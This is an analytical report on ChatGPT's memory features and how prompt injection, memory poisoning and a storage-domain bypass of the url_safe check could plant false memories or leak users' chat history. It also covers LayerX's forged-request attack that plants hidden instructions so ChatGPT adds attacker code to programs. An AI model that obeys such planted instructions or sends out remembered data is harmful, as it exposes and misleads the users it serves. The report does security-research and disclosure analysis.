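On April 10, 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now referenced all of a user's past conversations as well as saved memories. Subscribers to Plus and the more expensive individual plan, Pro, got the feature first. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just gave ChatGPT a much better memory* reported that the launch excluded the UK, the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland.

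According to OpenAI's release notes, subscribers in those countries gained access on May 8, with the feature off by default. Elsewhere, every Plus and Pro account that had memory turned on received it automatically. On June 3, free users got a lighter version meant for short-term continuity between conversations. Those in Europe had to switch it on, while those in other regions got it automatically if they used memory. Anyone who had opted out of memory stayed out, but outside Europe, old conversations began to shape new ones for users who had never changed their settings.

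OpenAI also promised that organisations would get the feature within weeks, but a December 2025 version of its *Memory FAQ* still listed it as unavailable to Enterprise customers and to universities on the Edu plan.

OpenAI did not connect this product change to any security report. In June 2026, OpenAI said that the April 2025 feature was the first version of "dreaming", a background process that builds memory from many chats. That version supplemented saved memories but was never good enough to replace them.

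### What the 2025 version contained

OpenAI did not publish how the feature worked, so the details come from reverse engineering. Rehberger got ChatGPT to display its system prompt in spring 2025, using a model called o3, and checked the results on a second account. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* lists five sections that came after the saved memories:

- Assistant Response Preferences held notes on how the user liked answers to look. Rehberger's main account had 15 of them.
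- Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights described subjects the user had discussed, in his case going back to late 2023.
- Helpful User Insights listed facts such as his name, city and profession.
- Recent Conversation Content covered about 40 of the latest chats. Each entry had a date, a summary of a few words and every message the user had typed, but none of ChatGPT's replies.
- User Interaction Metadata recorded the device, the plan, the age of the account and statistics about its use.

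Rehberger asked ChatGPT three times about distinctive conversations from about a year earlier, and it could not retrieve any of them. He had expected a search tool, but concluded that ChatGPT could not search old chats and relied on the text already in the prompt. "All your past conversations" therefore meant a profile drawn from those conversations, plus the user's side of the most recent ones. In January 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT better at finding specific details from old chats for Plus and Pro users.

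Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, recovered a similar profile from his own account. It listed his home town, his interest in databases and his fondness for pelicans, often with the months when he had discussed them. The metadata listed 30 of his last 121 messages as "good interaction quality" and nine as bad. He had first noticed the feature when he asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a sign for Half Moon Bay, where he lives, and ChatGPT explained that he had mentioned the town before.

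Models sometimes invent text when asked to show their instructions. Rehberger's copy referred to "3 memory-wipe events" that had never happened, which he attributed to recent chats about memory. Willison's request already named four of the headings, so his result does not confirm them independently. But the contents matched his real history, and Rehberger's August attack later extracted recent conversations from the prompt. The general structure is well supported, but the exact wording and number of entries are less certain.

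### Less control than with saved memories

The two kinds of memory differed in how much a user could see and change:

| | Saved memories | Chat-history reference in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The chat model, during the conversation | A background process, from many conversations |
| Can the user see each item? | Yes, in a list in Settings | No, the user can only ask ChatGPT |
| Can the user delete one item? | Yes, in the list or by asking | Only by asking ChatGPT to forget it, or by deleting or archiving the chats it came from |
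| Does a notice appear? | "Memory updated", though not every time | OpenAI documented none |

Dash, Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT also wrote nearly all saved memories unasked, so the difference in authorship is smaller than it looks. Timing matters more for security. ChatGPT saves a memory during the chat, when software could still block the bio tool or ask the user, but a background process works later, when the user may have no reason to think about that chat.

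Asking ChatGPT what it remembers is a poor substitute for a list, because the same model made up the memory-wipe events and may leave things out of its answer. Without a list, users also could not check whether a request to forget something had worked, and OpenAI's FAQ warned that ChatGPT might keep referring to a deleted memory for a few days.

Willison objected that he could no longer control what went into his prompts. With saved memories, he could read ChatGPT's notes and delete the unhelpful ones. Reading his profile reassured him a little, because its contents were well chosen and didn't overemphasize his sillier chats. Rehberger wanted users to be able to inspect the profile at any time and delete entries. He guessed that the feature was delayed in Europe because it lacked such a view, but OpenAI released it there in May without one.

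On January 15, 2026, OpenAI began showing Plus and Pro users which past chats ChatGPT had used to answer a question, listing them as sources users could open. This helps users trace a strange answer, but only after a past chat has affected it. OpenAI also cautions in its current guide that the sources may not show everything that shaped a response.

### The two switches

Users controlled memory with two settings, "Reference saved memories" and "Reference chat history". Turning off the first also turned off the second, but users could turn off the second alone.

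Turning off saved memories stopped ChatGPT from using the list but didn't delete it. If a user turned off chat history, OpenAI deleted within 30 days what ChatGPT had learned from past chats, but kept the chats themselves.

Users worried about poisoned memory were better off using saved memories alone, because every remembered item then appeared in a list. A web page could still add to that list. Users could not keep chat history on while turning the bio tool's notes off.

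Turning chat-history reference off and on again did not reliably remove false information either. According to OpenAI's current guide, after a user turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history. The user would have to find and delete the chat where the false claim arose, but in 2025 the interface did not link remembered claims to the chats they came from.

The separate switch may no longer be available to everyone. A user reported in *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's community forum, that it had disappeared from the Android, PC and web versions, although OpenAI's support staff said it was still there. The current guide describes the switch only for users whose settings include it.

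### Poisoning through chat history alone

No published demonstration shows an attacker planting lasting false information through chat history without also creating a saved memory. Rehberger came closest, writing in *How ChatGPT Remembers You* that a "very limited" prompt injection was possible, with some trickery, through the short summaries of recent chats. He promised to explain the method in a later post, but none is known to have followed. His statement is credible given his record, but it doesn't establish how much text an attacker could plant or whether that text would change ChatGPT's behaviour.

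The recovered design explains why this route was narrow. If a user asked ChatGPT to summarise a malicious page, Recent Conversation Content included only the user's request and the few words that described the chat, not the page or the summary. Rehberger suspected that OpenAI had left out ChatGPT's replies partly because including them would have made prompt injection a significant risk.

The user's own messages are a possible gap because they can include pasted text. The copy-and-paste trick that Samoilenko described in 2023 could presumably have put a website's words into this section. This is an inference from the structure, and nobody has published a test of it.

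Anything planted there would also have been temporary unless it reached the profile, because the section held only about 40 chats. Rehberger's own profile gives a small clue about how the background process handled false claims. It said he had repeatedly asked ChatGPT to remember "often fictional" facts to test its recall, so the process had identified these requests as tests. A plausible false claim about someone's diet or bank would give the process much less evidence that it was false.

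Experiments on other systems suggest that a separate memory writer is harder to poison but still vulnerable. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on documents containing planted claims. In one arrangement, the model that answered the user also wrote the memories. In the other, a separate memory manager observed the conversation and selected what to keep. When the claims were meant to change how the assistant behaved in conversation, the attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 99.8 percent of attempts under the first arrangement and 75 percent under the second. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 64.2 and 13.6 percent.

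These results don't show how often attacks on ChatGPT's background process would succeed, and that process may have read less of each conversation than the memory manager did. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attack by hand on the live ChatGPT website, where it planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases. They class ChatGPT as a system in which the model writes its own memories, so this result is evidence about saved memories. It shows that attackers could still poison them in 2026, which may be one reason researchers have done little work on poisoning through chat history.

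A long history of ordinary chats offers some protection against poisoning in systems that search their memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026) filled five memory systems, none of them ChatGPT's, with around 50 harmless sessions before testing poisoned content. The attacks still worked, but less well, because the planted items had to compete with genuine ones for retrieval. ChatGPT's 2025 version put the whole profile into every prompt, so a planted item in the profile would not have faced this competition.

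### The storage-domain leak

While studying the system prompt, Rehberger realised that an attacker could easily extract real information from chat history, though planting false information there was hard. The prompt contained the user's recent conversations, so an attacker could hide instructions in any page or file that ChatGPT read, telling it to pass those conversations on. The attacker then needed only a way past url_safe, the check on image addresses.

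Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes the attack. When a user asks ChatGPT about a web page or PDF, instructions in the page or file make the model write an image address that contains the user's recent conversations. The address is on windows.net, a domain Microsoft uses for Azure cloud storage. ChatGPT's address check allowed that domain, so ChatGPT requested the image and sent out the conversations as part of the address.

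Anyone can open an Azure storage account and read its logs, where the stolen text appeared. The check had treated the domain as safe because Microsoft owned it, although Microsoft's customers control what happens in their own accounts. Google's Bard and the email program Superhuman leaked data for much the same reason. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) warned developers to be very careful about approving domains where an attacker can set up a logging service.

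This attack needed only a single exposure to take what the user had already typed in other chats. Unlike SpAIware, it did not depend on writing to memory, so checking the list of saved memories was no defence.

Rehberger's demonstration leaked everything in the recent-conversations section of the prompt. He noted that the rest of the prompt, including saved memories and the profile, could leak in the same way. He withheld the exact instructions because the flaw had not been fixed, and he reported no real victims.

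Turning off chat-history reference should have limited the damage to the current chat and saved memories, because the prompt would no longer have included material from past conversations. The same should have been true for Enterprise and Edu customers, who did not have the feature. The bypass did not depend on chat-history reference and had already put the current conversation at risk before April 2025.

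### From the report to the fix

Rehberger reported the weakness to OpenAI in October 2024. Six months later, OpenAI launched chat-history reference, which greatly increased what the weakness could expose. Rehberger published about ten months after his report. In the month before, he had asked the company several times whether it had fixed the problem and received no update. Willison noted that other vendors in the same series of disclosures had 90 or 120 days.

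Before publication, Rehberger saw that the url_safe check was no longer visible in the user's browser. OpenAI may have moved it to its own servers, as he had recommended in December 2023, but he could not tell what else had changed.

In early 2026, he wrote in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that OpenAI had added protections "around August 2025" and that these had stopped the attacks he published that month. His account is the main evidence that OpenAI closed the storage-domain route. He was the person best placed to know, but he gave no exact date and described no formal retest. The evidence for the macOS fix is stronger because he could tie that fix to a particular version of the app.

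OpenAI did not attribute the change to his report. The change closed a reported vulnerability, but the company had known about the bypass since 2024, and nothing shows what prompted it to act. It may have acted because of the report, the coming publication or a wider redesign already under way.

The fix applied only to this way of getting data out of ChatGPT. In November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* reported more ways to steal information from users' memories and chat history, this time in GPT-5.

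### Rehberger's three recommendations

Rehberger's post lists three recommendations to OpenAI. The first is to restrict url_safe and publish the domains it trusts. The second is a finding, that two trusted domains, windows.net and apache.org, let him read the server logs, and the obvious remedy was to stop trusting them. The third is to let Enterprise administrators configure url_safe themselves.

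Keeping the list secret had protected users poorly, since Rehberger had found the bypasses from outside and quickly turned one into a working attack. If the list had been public, other researchers or Microsoft's own engineers could have pointed out the storage domain much earlier, though publishing it would also have helped attackers.

Letting companies configure the check would have helped those with security staff. A firm that did not need images from Azure storage could have blocked them while it waited for OpenAI to act. Free and Plus users, who made up much of the user base for chat-history reference, would not have benefited.

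Removing the two domains would have been the quickest fix, but it would not have fully solved the problem. Rehberger had found other usable domains that took more effort to explain, and any large hosting service could become another. OpenAI's later public-address rule avoids this problem by checking whether the exact address was already public, regardless of who owns the domain.

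## Memory in ChatGPT agent and the Atlas browser

In July 2025, while Rehberger was still asking OpenAI whether it had fixed the storage-domain leak, the company released ChatGPT agent, which could click, type and fill in forms on websites. OpenAI left memory out of it so that attackers could not use hidden instructions to steal data from ChatGPT's memory. Three months later, OpenAI released the Atlas browser, which included ChatGPT's memory and added browser memories, drawn from the pages a user visited. Dots, the personal agents OpenAI launched in September 2026, also start with ChatGPT's memory.

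### Why acting while logged in raises the risk

ChatGPT agent combined two earlier products: Operator, which used websites through a remote browser, and deep research, which searched and summarised many sources. It could also run code and read connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), this was the first time users could ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web. To let the agent work inside an account, the user took control of its browser and logged in. OpenAI did not collect what the user typed while in control, but the agent could use the account afterwards, and the login lasted as long as the website's cookies allowed.

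An agent like this can leak data in more ways than a chatbot that only writes answers. It can leak remembered details by loading images, the method SpAIware used, by typing them into a form on the attacker's site, or by sending them in a message from the user's account.

A false memory can also do more damage when ChatGPT acts as an agent. Suppose a web page has planted a preference for a certain online shop. ChatGPT might recommend the shop in an ordinary chat, but an agent might order from it using the user's account and saved card.

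OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before it completed a purchase or sent an email. In tests reported in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it asked in 91 percent of the cases where it should have, and in every case that involved a financial transaction. OpenAI considered the 91 percent an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were scoring errors. Confirmation would stop an order the user never wanted. It would work less well in the shop example, because the user did ask for the goods and the request would not reveal why the agent had picked that seller.

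### Memory left out of ChatGPT agent

The launch post does not mention memory. The system card, which OpenAI published the same day, lists disabling memory as one of six defences against prompt injection. OpenAI explained that an injection might try to steal data from memory, and said it might revisit the decision.

The test results in the system card support this caution. On a set of difficult cases in the visual browser, the model ignored irrelevant instructions 95 percent of the time. When the instructions were specifically about stealing data, it resisted in 78 percent of cases if the data was already in the conversation and in 67 percent if it had to fetch the data first. The version of Operator based on the o3 model had scored 80 and 75 percent on the same two tests. These figures are not estimates of how often real attacks would succeed, because the tests measured the model without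 the filters and confirmations around it and used scenarios that testers had found while trying to break the system.

With memory on, every task would have started with personal data already in the conversation. Users could limit the agent's access to connected apps, and the launch post advised them to disconnect any app that a task did not need. Memory is harder to limit this way because ChatGPT loads it for every task. An agent booking a restaurant may need to know about an allergy, but it does not need notes about the user's job or family. Leaving memory out made the agent less personal, but it protected those notes even when the model failed to recognise an attack.

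OpenAI's explanation covers only theft, not poisoned memory. If disabling memory had the same effect as the switch in Settings, it also helped against poisoning, because a hostile page could not have planted a memory through the agent, and a false memory from an earlier chat could not have influenced the agent's actions. There may have been a gap, because users could turn on agent mode at any point in a conversation. The system card's entry on memory does not cover what happened if ChatGPT had already drawn on memories in that chat.

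The decision was a precaution against prompt injection in general. OpenAI did not connect it to Rehberger's reports or any other disclosure, although several security organisations had tested the agent for data theft during its development.

It is unclear whether OpenAI later enabled memory for ChatGPT agent. The release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), record no change to memory, but they end on August 8, 2025, when Enterprise and Edu customers gained access. The AI Agent Index entry *ChatGPT Agent* also lists memory as disabled at launch, but it relies on the system card. Agent mode still existed in June 2026, when *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (Constantin, 2026) listed it among the features that Lockdown Mode turns off. OpenAI has since labelled the agent's launch post outdated and refers readers to newer products.

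### What Atlas remembered

OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT in a sidebar, for Mac in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, ChatGPT's memory was built in, so a conversation about the page on screen could draw on past chats. OpenAI also gave Plus, Pro and Business users a preview of agent mode in the browser. Atlas therefore combined remembered data, logged-in websites and an agent in one program, though this does not prove that agent mode itself could read memory.

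Browser memories were a separate feature that users could turn on during setup or later in Settings. As the user browsed, Atlas sent the content of web pages to OpenAI's servers, where software summarised it. OpenAI then used the summaries to write and update short statements about the user. In one example from *ChatGPT Atlas*, an OpenAI help page on data controls and privacy, the user regularly visits two websites for speciality tea. In another, the user is planning a trip to Big Sur, and the statement names the sites they have consulted.

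OpenAI applied filters designed to keep out identifying details, such as government ID numbers, bank account numbers, passwords and addresses, and private data, such as medical records and financial information. It made no summaries for certain sensitive sites, including adult sites. It deleted the page content right after summarising it, and deleted the summaries within seven days. The help page gives no time limit for the browser memories themselves. Users with macOS 26 could have their own computer write the summaries, so the page content never reached OpenAI.

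The filters did not catch everything that users might consider sensitive. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Atlas is a privacy minefield* describes a test by Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation. She found that Atlas had saved the name of a real doctor and information about sexual and reproductive health services from Planned Parenthood Direct. OpenAI's software may have allowed this because a visit to a clinic's website is not a medical record, but the visit reveals much the same thing about the user. Because only one person ran the test, it is unclear how often this happened.

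Users had several controls, which affected browser memories in different ways:

| What the user did | Effect on browser memories |
|---|---|
| Turned off "Reference browser memories" in Settings | Disabled the feature and left ChatGPT's ordinary memory unchanged |
| Hid a page from ChatGPT with a button in the address bar | Kept the page out of browser memories and out of ChatGPT's answers |
| Opened an incognito window | Signed the user out of ChatGPT, so nothing from the session reached the account's memories |
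| Archived a browser memory | Stopped ChatGPT from using it but did not delete it |
| Deleted browsing history | Deleted the memories that came from it |
| Deleted all ChatGPT chats | Left browser memories in place |

Incognito windows had limits as a privacy measure. OpenAI kept chats from signed-out users for 30 days to detect abuse, separately from any account.

OpenAI describes browser memories and ChatGPT's ordinary memory as separate, with independent controls, but browser memories took the user's custom instructions and saved memories into account. A false saved memory could therefore have affected what Atlas recorded about the user's browsing, although OpenAI does not explain how the software used this information. Browser memories also informed chats, and if the user allowed OpenAI to train its models on chats, the training data could include those memories.

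Deleting browsing history also deleted the associated browser memories, so OpenAI must have kept some record of which visits each memory came from. Saved memories had no such record at launch. Such a record makes it much easier to clean up after visiting a malicious page, provided the user knows which page it was.

### Whether a page could plant a browser memory

To plant a saved memory, an attacker had to trick the model into calling the bio tool. This was unnecessary with browser memories, a feature designed to turn page content into remembered statements. When it was on, a user only had to visit a page for the feature to process its text.

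The filters offered little obvious protection against this. OpenAI describes them as "safety and sensitive data filters", but all its examples concern private information that should stay out. A false statement that the user prefers a certain lender contains nothing private. The help page does not mention checking whether a statement is true or whether it came from hidden text on a web page.

This reasoning is based on the published design and does not show that an attack would have worked. The summarising software may have ignored hidden text, or recorded only which subjects and sites a user returned to, which a single page could hardly falsify. The separate memory writers that Pulipaka and colleagues tested on other systems were harder to poison but still vulnerable.

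From February 18, 2026, ChatGPT could also use browser memories to help sort a user's open tabs into groups, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas release notes*. A false memory used this way would do little harm beyond putting a tab in the wrong group.

### LayerX's "tainted memories"

In the month Atlas launched, the browser security company LayerX reported a way to write to ChatGPT's memory without the model having to read a malicious page. NHI Mgmt Group's commentary on the finding, *ChatGPT Atlas memory injection exposes a new agentic browser risk*, dates the report to October 27, 2025. The report concerned ChatGPT's ordinary memory, not the browser memories in Atlas.

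The method was cross-site request forgery, an attack on websites that is much older than chatbots. When someone logs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user, and the browser attaches it to later requests to that site. If the user then opens a malicious page, that page can make the browser send the site a request chosen by the attacker. If the browser attaches the cookie to this request too, the site may treat it as coming from the user. Attackers have used this method to change the email address on an account or to transfer money.

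LayerX describes an attack in which a user logged in to ChatGPT clicks a link to a malicious page. The page sends ChatGPT a forged request that puts hidden instructions into the user's memory, and ChatGPT follows them the next time the user asks it something. Because memory is tied to the account, the instructions also take effect on the user's other devices and in other browsers.

The recall and the harm are the same as in Rehberger's attacks, but the attacker writes the memory through a forged request that the web server accepts as the user's own, not by deceiving the model with a prompt injection. The user does not have to ask ChatGPT about the page, and training the model to resist injections would not stop the request from reaching the server. Rehberger's proposal to restrict tools after outside content enters a chat would not help either, because the attack does not need such a chat.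 OpenAI made a similar distinction when it described prompt injection as a threat to browser agents in addition to traditional web risks such as software vulnerabilities.

Forged requests are also easier to stop than prompt injection, because a website can check where a request came from without interpreting its text. The usual defence is an anti-forgery token, a secret value that the site places in its pages and requires with every request that changes something. A malicious page on another site cannot read the token, so its request fails. The site can also check the Origin header, where the browser records which site triggered the request, or set the SameSite attribute on its cookies so the browser leaves them off requests from other sites.

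### The evidence for LayerX's claim

LayerX withheld the technical details so that attackers could not copy the method. That is normal before a company has fixed a flaw, but it means outsiders can't check the forged request, which is the most important step.

One of the two most important questions about that step is how the request carried the user's login. Chrome has for years left cookies off many cross-site requests unless the website configures the cookies differently, and Atlas used the same underlying browser software, Chromium. LayerX writes that the user's browser holds a "cookie or token". A browser can attach a cookie automatically, but if ChatGPT's own page has to add a token to each request, a request from another site would normally arrive without it.

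It is also unclear what the request did once it arrived. LayerX writes that such attacks can query an AI system or inject instructions into it. If the request sent a chat message in the user's name, memory would have changed only if the model then saved something, and the message might have appeared in the user's chat history. If the request wrote to the memory store directly, no answer would have appeared on screen, and probably no "Memory updated" notice either.

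LayerX's published demonstration covers the last stage of the attack. A user asks ChatGPT to write a program, and ChatGPT, following the planted instructions, adds a command that fetches more code from the attacker's server. LayerX describes this as executing remote code, but the code runs only if the user runs the program. ChatGPT also added a warning, which LayerX considered easy to miss, and LayerX acknowledges that ChatGPT may block some attempts. The demonstration makes it plausible that a planted memory could lead to unsafe code, but it does not show how the instructions got into memory.

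LayerX presented the flaw as the first vulnerability in Atlas, although it said ChatGPT users were at risk in any browser. It argued that Atlas users were in more danger because Atlas kept them logged in to ChatGPT by default and did little to block phishing. Atlas did keep users logged in, but many people who use ChatGPT in Chrome are logged in too.

To support this, LayerX opened 103 malicious pages in Atlas, which stopped 5.8 percent of them. In its tests, Edge stopped 53 percent and Chrome 47 percent, while two other AI browsers, Comet and Genspark, stopped 7 percent. LayerX concluded that Atlas users were "up to 90%" more exposed. By its figures, Atlas let through about 78 percent more of the pages than Chrome and about 100 percent more than Edge, which average to roughly 90 percent.

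LayerX sells protection against the problem it measured, and it chose the pages for the test. It had also tested some of the other browsers earlier, which matters because browsers constantly update their lists of dangerous sites. Even so, the gap is large enough that Atlas probably had weaker protection at launch. Better phishing protection would have made users less likely to reach a malicious page, but it would not have stopped a forged request from a page that the browser did not recognise as dangerous.

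LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI, but its post doesn't mention a reply or a fix. OpenAI could have fixed the flaw on its own servers without users noticing. Without technical details, an independent test or a statement from OpenAI, it's uncertain whether the flaw worked as described, and nobody has shown that it has been fixed.

### The end of Atlas

OpenAI stopped supporting Atlas less than a year after launching it. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the company planned to announce the decision on July 9, 2026 and shut the browser down on August 9. It moved the agent's browser features into the ChatGPT desktop app, which can handle several tabs, downloads and account logins, and offered an extension for Chrome users.

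OpenAI presented the removal of Atlas, the browser that collected browser memories, as a product change and did not connect it to a security report. The removal did not address LayerX's claim, which concerned ChatGPT accounts in every browser. ChatGPT also still included an agent that works in logged-in accounts.

Former Atlas users may still have data to delete. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* warns them not to assume that uninstalling Atlas or changing their ChatGPT memory settings deletes browser memories. Deleting ChatGPT chats doesn't delete those memories either. Users with questions or requests about this data must contact OpenAI through its Privacy Portal or support staff, rather than opening a list in Settings.

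### Memory in dots

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched dots, which it describes in *Introducing dots* as always-on agents. Each dot has its own computer, works with the apps that the user connects and can continue a project between conversations. It also has access to information ChatGPT already has. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that a dot "starts with context from ChatGPT memory" and learns how the user likes to work.

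OpenAI made the opposite choice in July 2025, when it left memory out of ChatGPT agent. The models have changed since then, so the 2025 test results are a poor guide to how well a dot resists hidden instructions. But the reason for leaving memory out still applies, because a dot reads outside content, remembers information about the user and can contact other services.

Since December 2, 2026, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with saved logins, with the user's approval. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), an article on a security news site, reports that the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. If the login comes from the password manager 1Password, the model does not see the password, according to OpenAI. But a dot that follows a hidden instruction or a false memory does not need the password while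 the session is open. Xcelcor adds that, according to OpenAI, its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but do not remove it. Xcelcor advises users to check what their dot remembers before they approve a login.

False information may be hard to remove completely. OpenAI tells users who want ChatGPT to forget something to remove it wherever it appears in the memory summary, saved memories, chats, stored files and connected apps. Someone who deletes only the saved memory could leave a copy that ChatGPT can still use.

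At launch, ChatGPT agent had a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites such as email and banking, which paused the work when the user became inactive or left the conversation. Dots are meant to work while the user is away. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules that users set and a separate check before a dot acts. These could stop a dot from sending private data to a stranger, but they may be less useful if a planted preference leads the dot to order from the wrong shop, because the order could comply with every rule the user has set.

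## Project-only memory and temporary chats

ChatGPT users can limit which chats a poisoned memory affects without turning memory off. Project-only memory, which OpenAI introduced in August 2025, restricts ChatGPT's recall to chats within one project. A temporary chat creates no memories, though since August 2026 it can use existing ones if the user allows it. Neither feature stops a malicious file from misleading ChatGPT in the chat where the user opens it.

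### The project boundary

A project is a folder of related chats, files and instructions. On August 22, 2025, OpenAI began letting users choose project-only memory, but only when they created a project. The option came first to the website and the Windows app, with the macOS and mobile apps due within weeks. Free users did not have projects until September 3.

According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, a chat in a project with project-only memory can draw on other chats in that project but not on chats outside it, and outside chats cannot draw on the project. Under the default setting, most plans let chats inside and outside a project draw on each other. On Enterprise and Edu plans, project chats never mix with outside conversations, but under the default setting they still use saved memories.

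Project-only chats do not use the user's existing saved memories, so the false claim about mushrooms should have no effect there. OpenAI does not explain on its help page what happens if ChatGPT tries to save a new memory in a project-only chat. But in August 2025 the company promised that ChatGPT would not carry anything from the project into later chats outside it, which would have to include saved memories.

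The setting should also limit which chats an attacker can steal. Rehberger's storage-domain attack could leak the user's other recent chats, but a malicious file opened in a project-only chat should expose only conversations from the same project. Connected apps are a separate risk, since users can still use them in project chats. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may ask you to confirm" before an app searches outside the project.

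To use project-only memory, users must turn on memory for the whole account. If the account has separate switches for saved memories and chat history, most plans require both to be on. A cautious user who had turned off chat-history reference would have to turn it back on, and ChatGPT could then draw on past conversations in ordinary chats too. Users also have to set project-only memory for each project.

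Since August 14, 2026, users have been able to change an existing project's memory setting if they have not shared the project. Switching to project-only memory removes the project's information from memory used outside it, though this can take a few hours. Someone who discovers a malicious file in a project could use the switch to contain it. It is unclear whether the removal covers older saved memories, which OpenAI described in 2024 as not linked to specific conversations.

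### False information inside a project

A false claim can still spread within the project. If a user opens a malicious file in one chat, later chats in the project can refer to that conversation. If the user adds the file to the project itself, ChatGPT can consult it in every project chat, so the attacker does not need to write to memory. Users can also add a Slack channel or Google Drive folder as a source, and other people may be able to change its contents later.

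OpenAI provides no list of project memories. To stop ChatGPT from using a conversation, the user has to delete it or, where the settings permit, move it to another project. That requires knowing which chat contains the false claim.

Shared projects, which OpenAI opened to all users on October 23, 2025, always use project-only memory, even after the owner removes every other member. ChatGPT cannot use a member's own memories or custom instructions in a shared project, so one person's poisoned memory should not affect the group.

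Content that one member adds to a shared project can affect the answers other members get, because ChatGPT can draw on all the project's chats and files when it answers anyone in it. Some plans allow 100 collaborators. Members with edit access can add files and rewrite the project's instructions, and those with chat access can add chats. If the owner lets anyone with the link join, a stranger who obtains it could add false information openly, without hiding any instructions. This is an inference from OpenAI's description of shared projects, but it suggests that the project boundary doesn't protect members from an untrustworthy member.

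### Temporary chats before and after August 2026

OpenAI introduced temporary chats alongside memory in February 2024, for people who wanted conversations without it. Campus Technology's *ChatGPT Piloting Selective 'Memory' Feature* (2024) quoted OpenAI's FAQ, in which the company promised "a blank slate". A reporter who tried the early version for VentureBeat's *How to use ChatGPT's new memory feature, temporary chats and chat history* found that the temporary chat did not appear to have access to stored memories. As of June 12, 2026, OpenAI's release notes still stated that temporary chats did not use or create memories.

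On August 27, 2026, OpenAI began letting users choose between two kinds of temporary chat. They make the choice before sending the first message and cannot change it afterwards. A personalised chat can use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, the add-ons ChatGPT now uses to reach connected apps. An unpersonalised chat uses none of these. Neither kind creates or updates memories while the chat remains temporary.

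In a personalised temporary chat, therefore, a malicious file cannot add anything to memory, but a false memory saved months earlier can still affect the answers. A stored instruction like the one in SpAIware would be more serious, because it could make ChatGPT try to send out a conversation that the user had deliberately kept temporary. The temporary chat setting would not prevent this leak, though OpenAI's controls on outgoing data might.

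The default matters because many users will not look at the menu. Notebookcheck (2026), a technology news site, reported two days after the change that unpersonalised was the default, and found both options on a free account in Germany. OpenAI now states on its help page for projects that personalisation is on by default and that ChatGPT remembers the user's choice. This statement follows a table about Enterprise and Edu workspaces, so it may not apply to every account. OpenAI's release notes for September and October 2026 do not mention a new default. Where personalisation is on by default, a user who still expects the chat to start without memories could bring a poisoned one into it without realising.

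Even in an unpersonalised chat, safety features may use limited information from previous conversations in rare, high-risk situations, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

### Saving a temporary chat

The August update also let users save a temporary chat, which turns it into a regular one even if it began unpersonalised. If memory is on, ChatGPT may then use the conversation to personalise later answers. A false claim that could not enter memory while the chat was temporary could therefore enter it after the user saves the chat.

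When a user saves the chat, OpenAI may also save uploaded files to the user's Library, a collection of files kept in ChatGPT. OpenAI lists Library files among the sources that memory can draw on in some plans and regions. Deleting the saved chat might therefore leave the malicious file where memory can still use it.

### Locked chats

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI began releasing locked chats, which a four-digit PIN hides from a user's history and search. A locked chat can use what ChatGPT remembers from regular chats, but new messages in it do not personalise regular chats.

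Locked chats may still influence one another. Two months before the release, Android Authority's *ChatGPT could soon let you lock chats behind a PIN or fingerprint* (2026) found text in an Android version of ChatGPT saying that new messages could personalise other locked chats. OpenAI's *Using locked chats in ChatGPT* mentions remembered information stored only within locked chats, which fits this.

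An existing poisoned memory can therefore affect a locked chat, but a false claim that ChatGPT picks up in a locked chat should affect only locked chats. Locking does not remove what ChatGPT has already remembered, so the user has to lock the chat before opening the malicious file. Permanently unlocking the chat makes the full conversation available to regular memory again. Resetting the PIN deletes whatever ChatGPT remembered only in locked chats, but it also deletes every locked chat, and OpenAI cannot recover them.

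### One malicious file in four kinds of chat

Suppose a user's saved memories contain the false claim about mushrooms. The user then receives a PDF brochure for kitchen equipment with a hidden instruction for ChatGPT to remember that the user prefers a particular shop. The table compares what could happen in each kind of chat. "Tested" means that independent researchers have demonstrated the result, and "documented" means that it is based on OpenAI's description.

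| Where the user opens the PDF | Can the shop claim enter memory? | Where could ChatGPT recall it later? | Can the mushroom claim act here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Tested: yes | Tested: in new chats | Tested: yes |
| Project-only chat | Documented: not in memory used outside the project | Documented: only in chats of the same project | Documented: no |
| Personalised temporary chat | Documented: no | Documented: nowhere, unless the user saves the chat | Documented: yes |
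| Unpersonalised temporary chat | Documented: no | Documented: nowhere, unless the user saves the chat | Documented: no |

The first row is based on Rehberger's 2024 tests with documents, and Pulipaka and colleagues showed in 2026 that the memory write still worked. The last cell of the table is supported by VentureBeat's trial, which was a quick look at the 2024 version and not a security test.

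The documented cells describe how OpenAI intends the features to work, but an app can fail to implement them fully, as the macOS app did when it shipped without url_safe. OpenAI also does not explain how much of an opened file later chats in a project can access. They might have access only to a short summary of the conversation, which might omit the shop claim.

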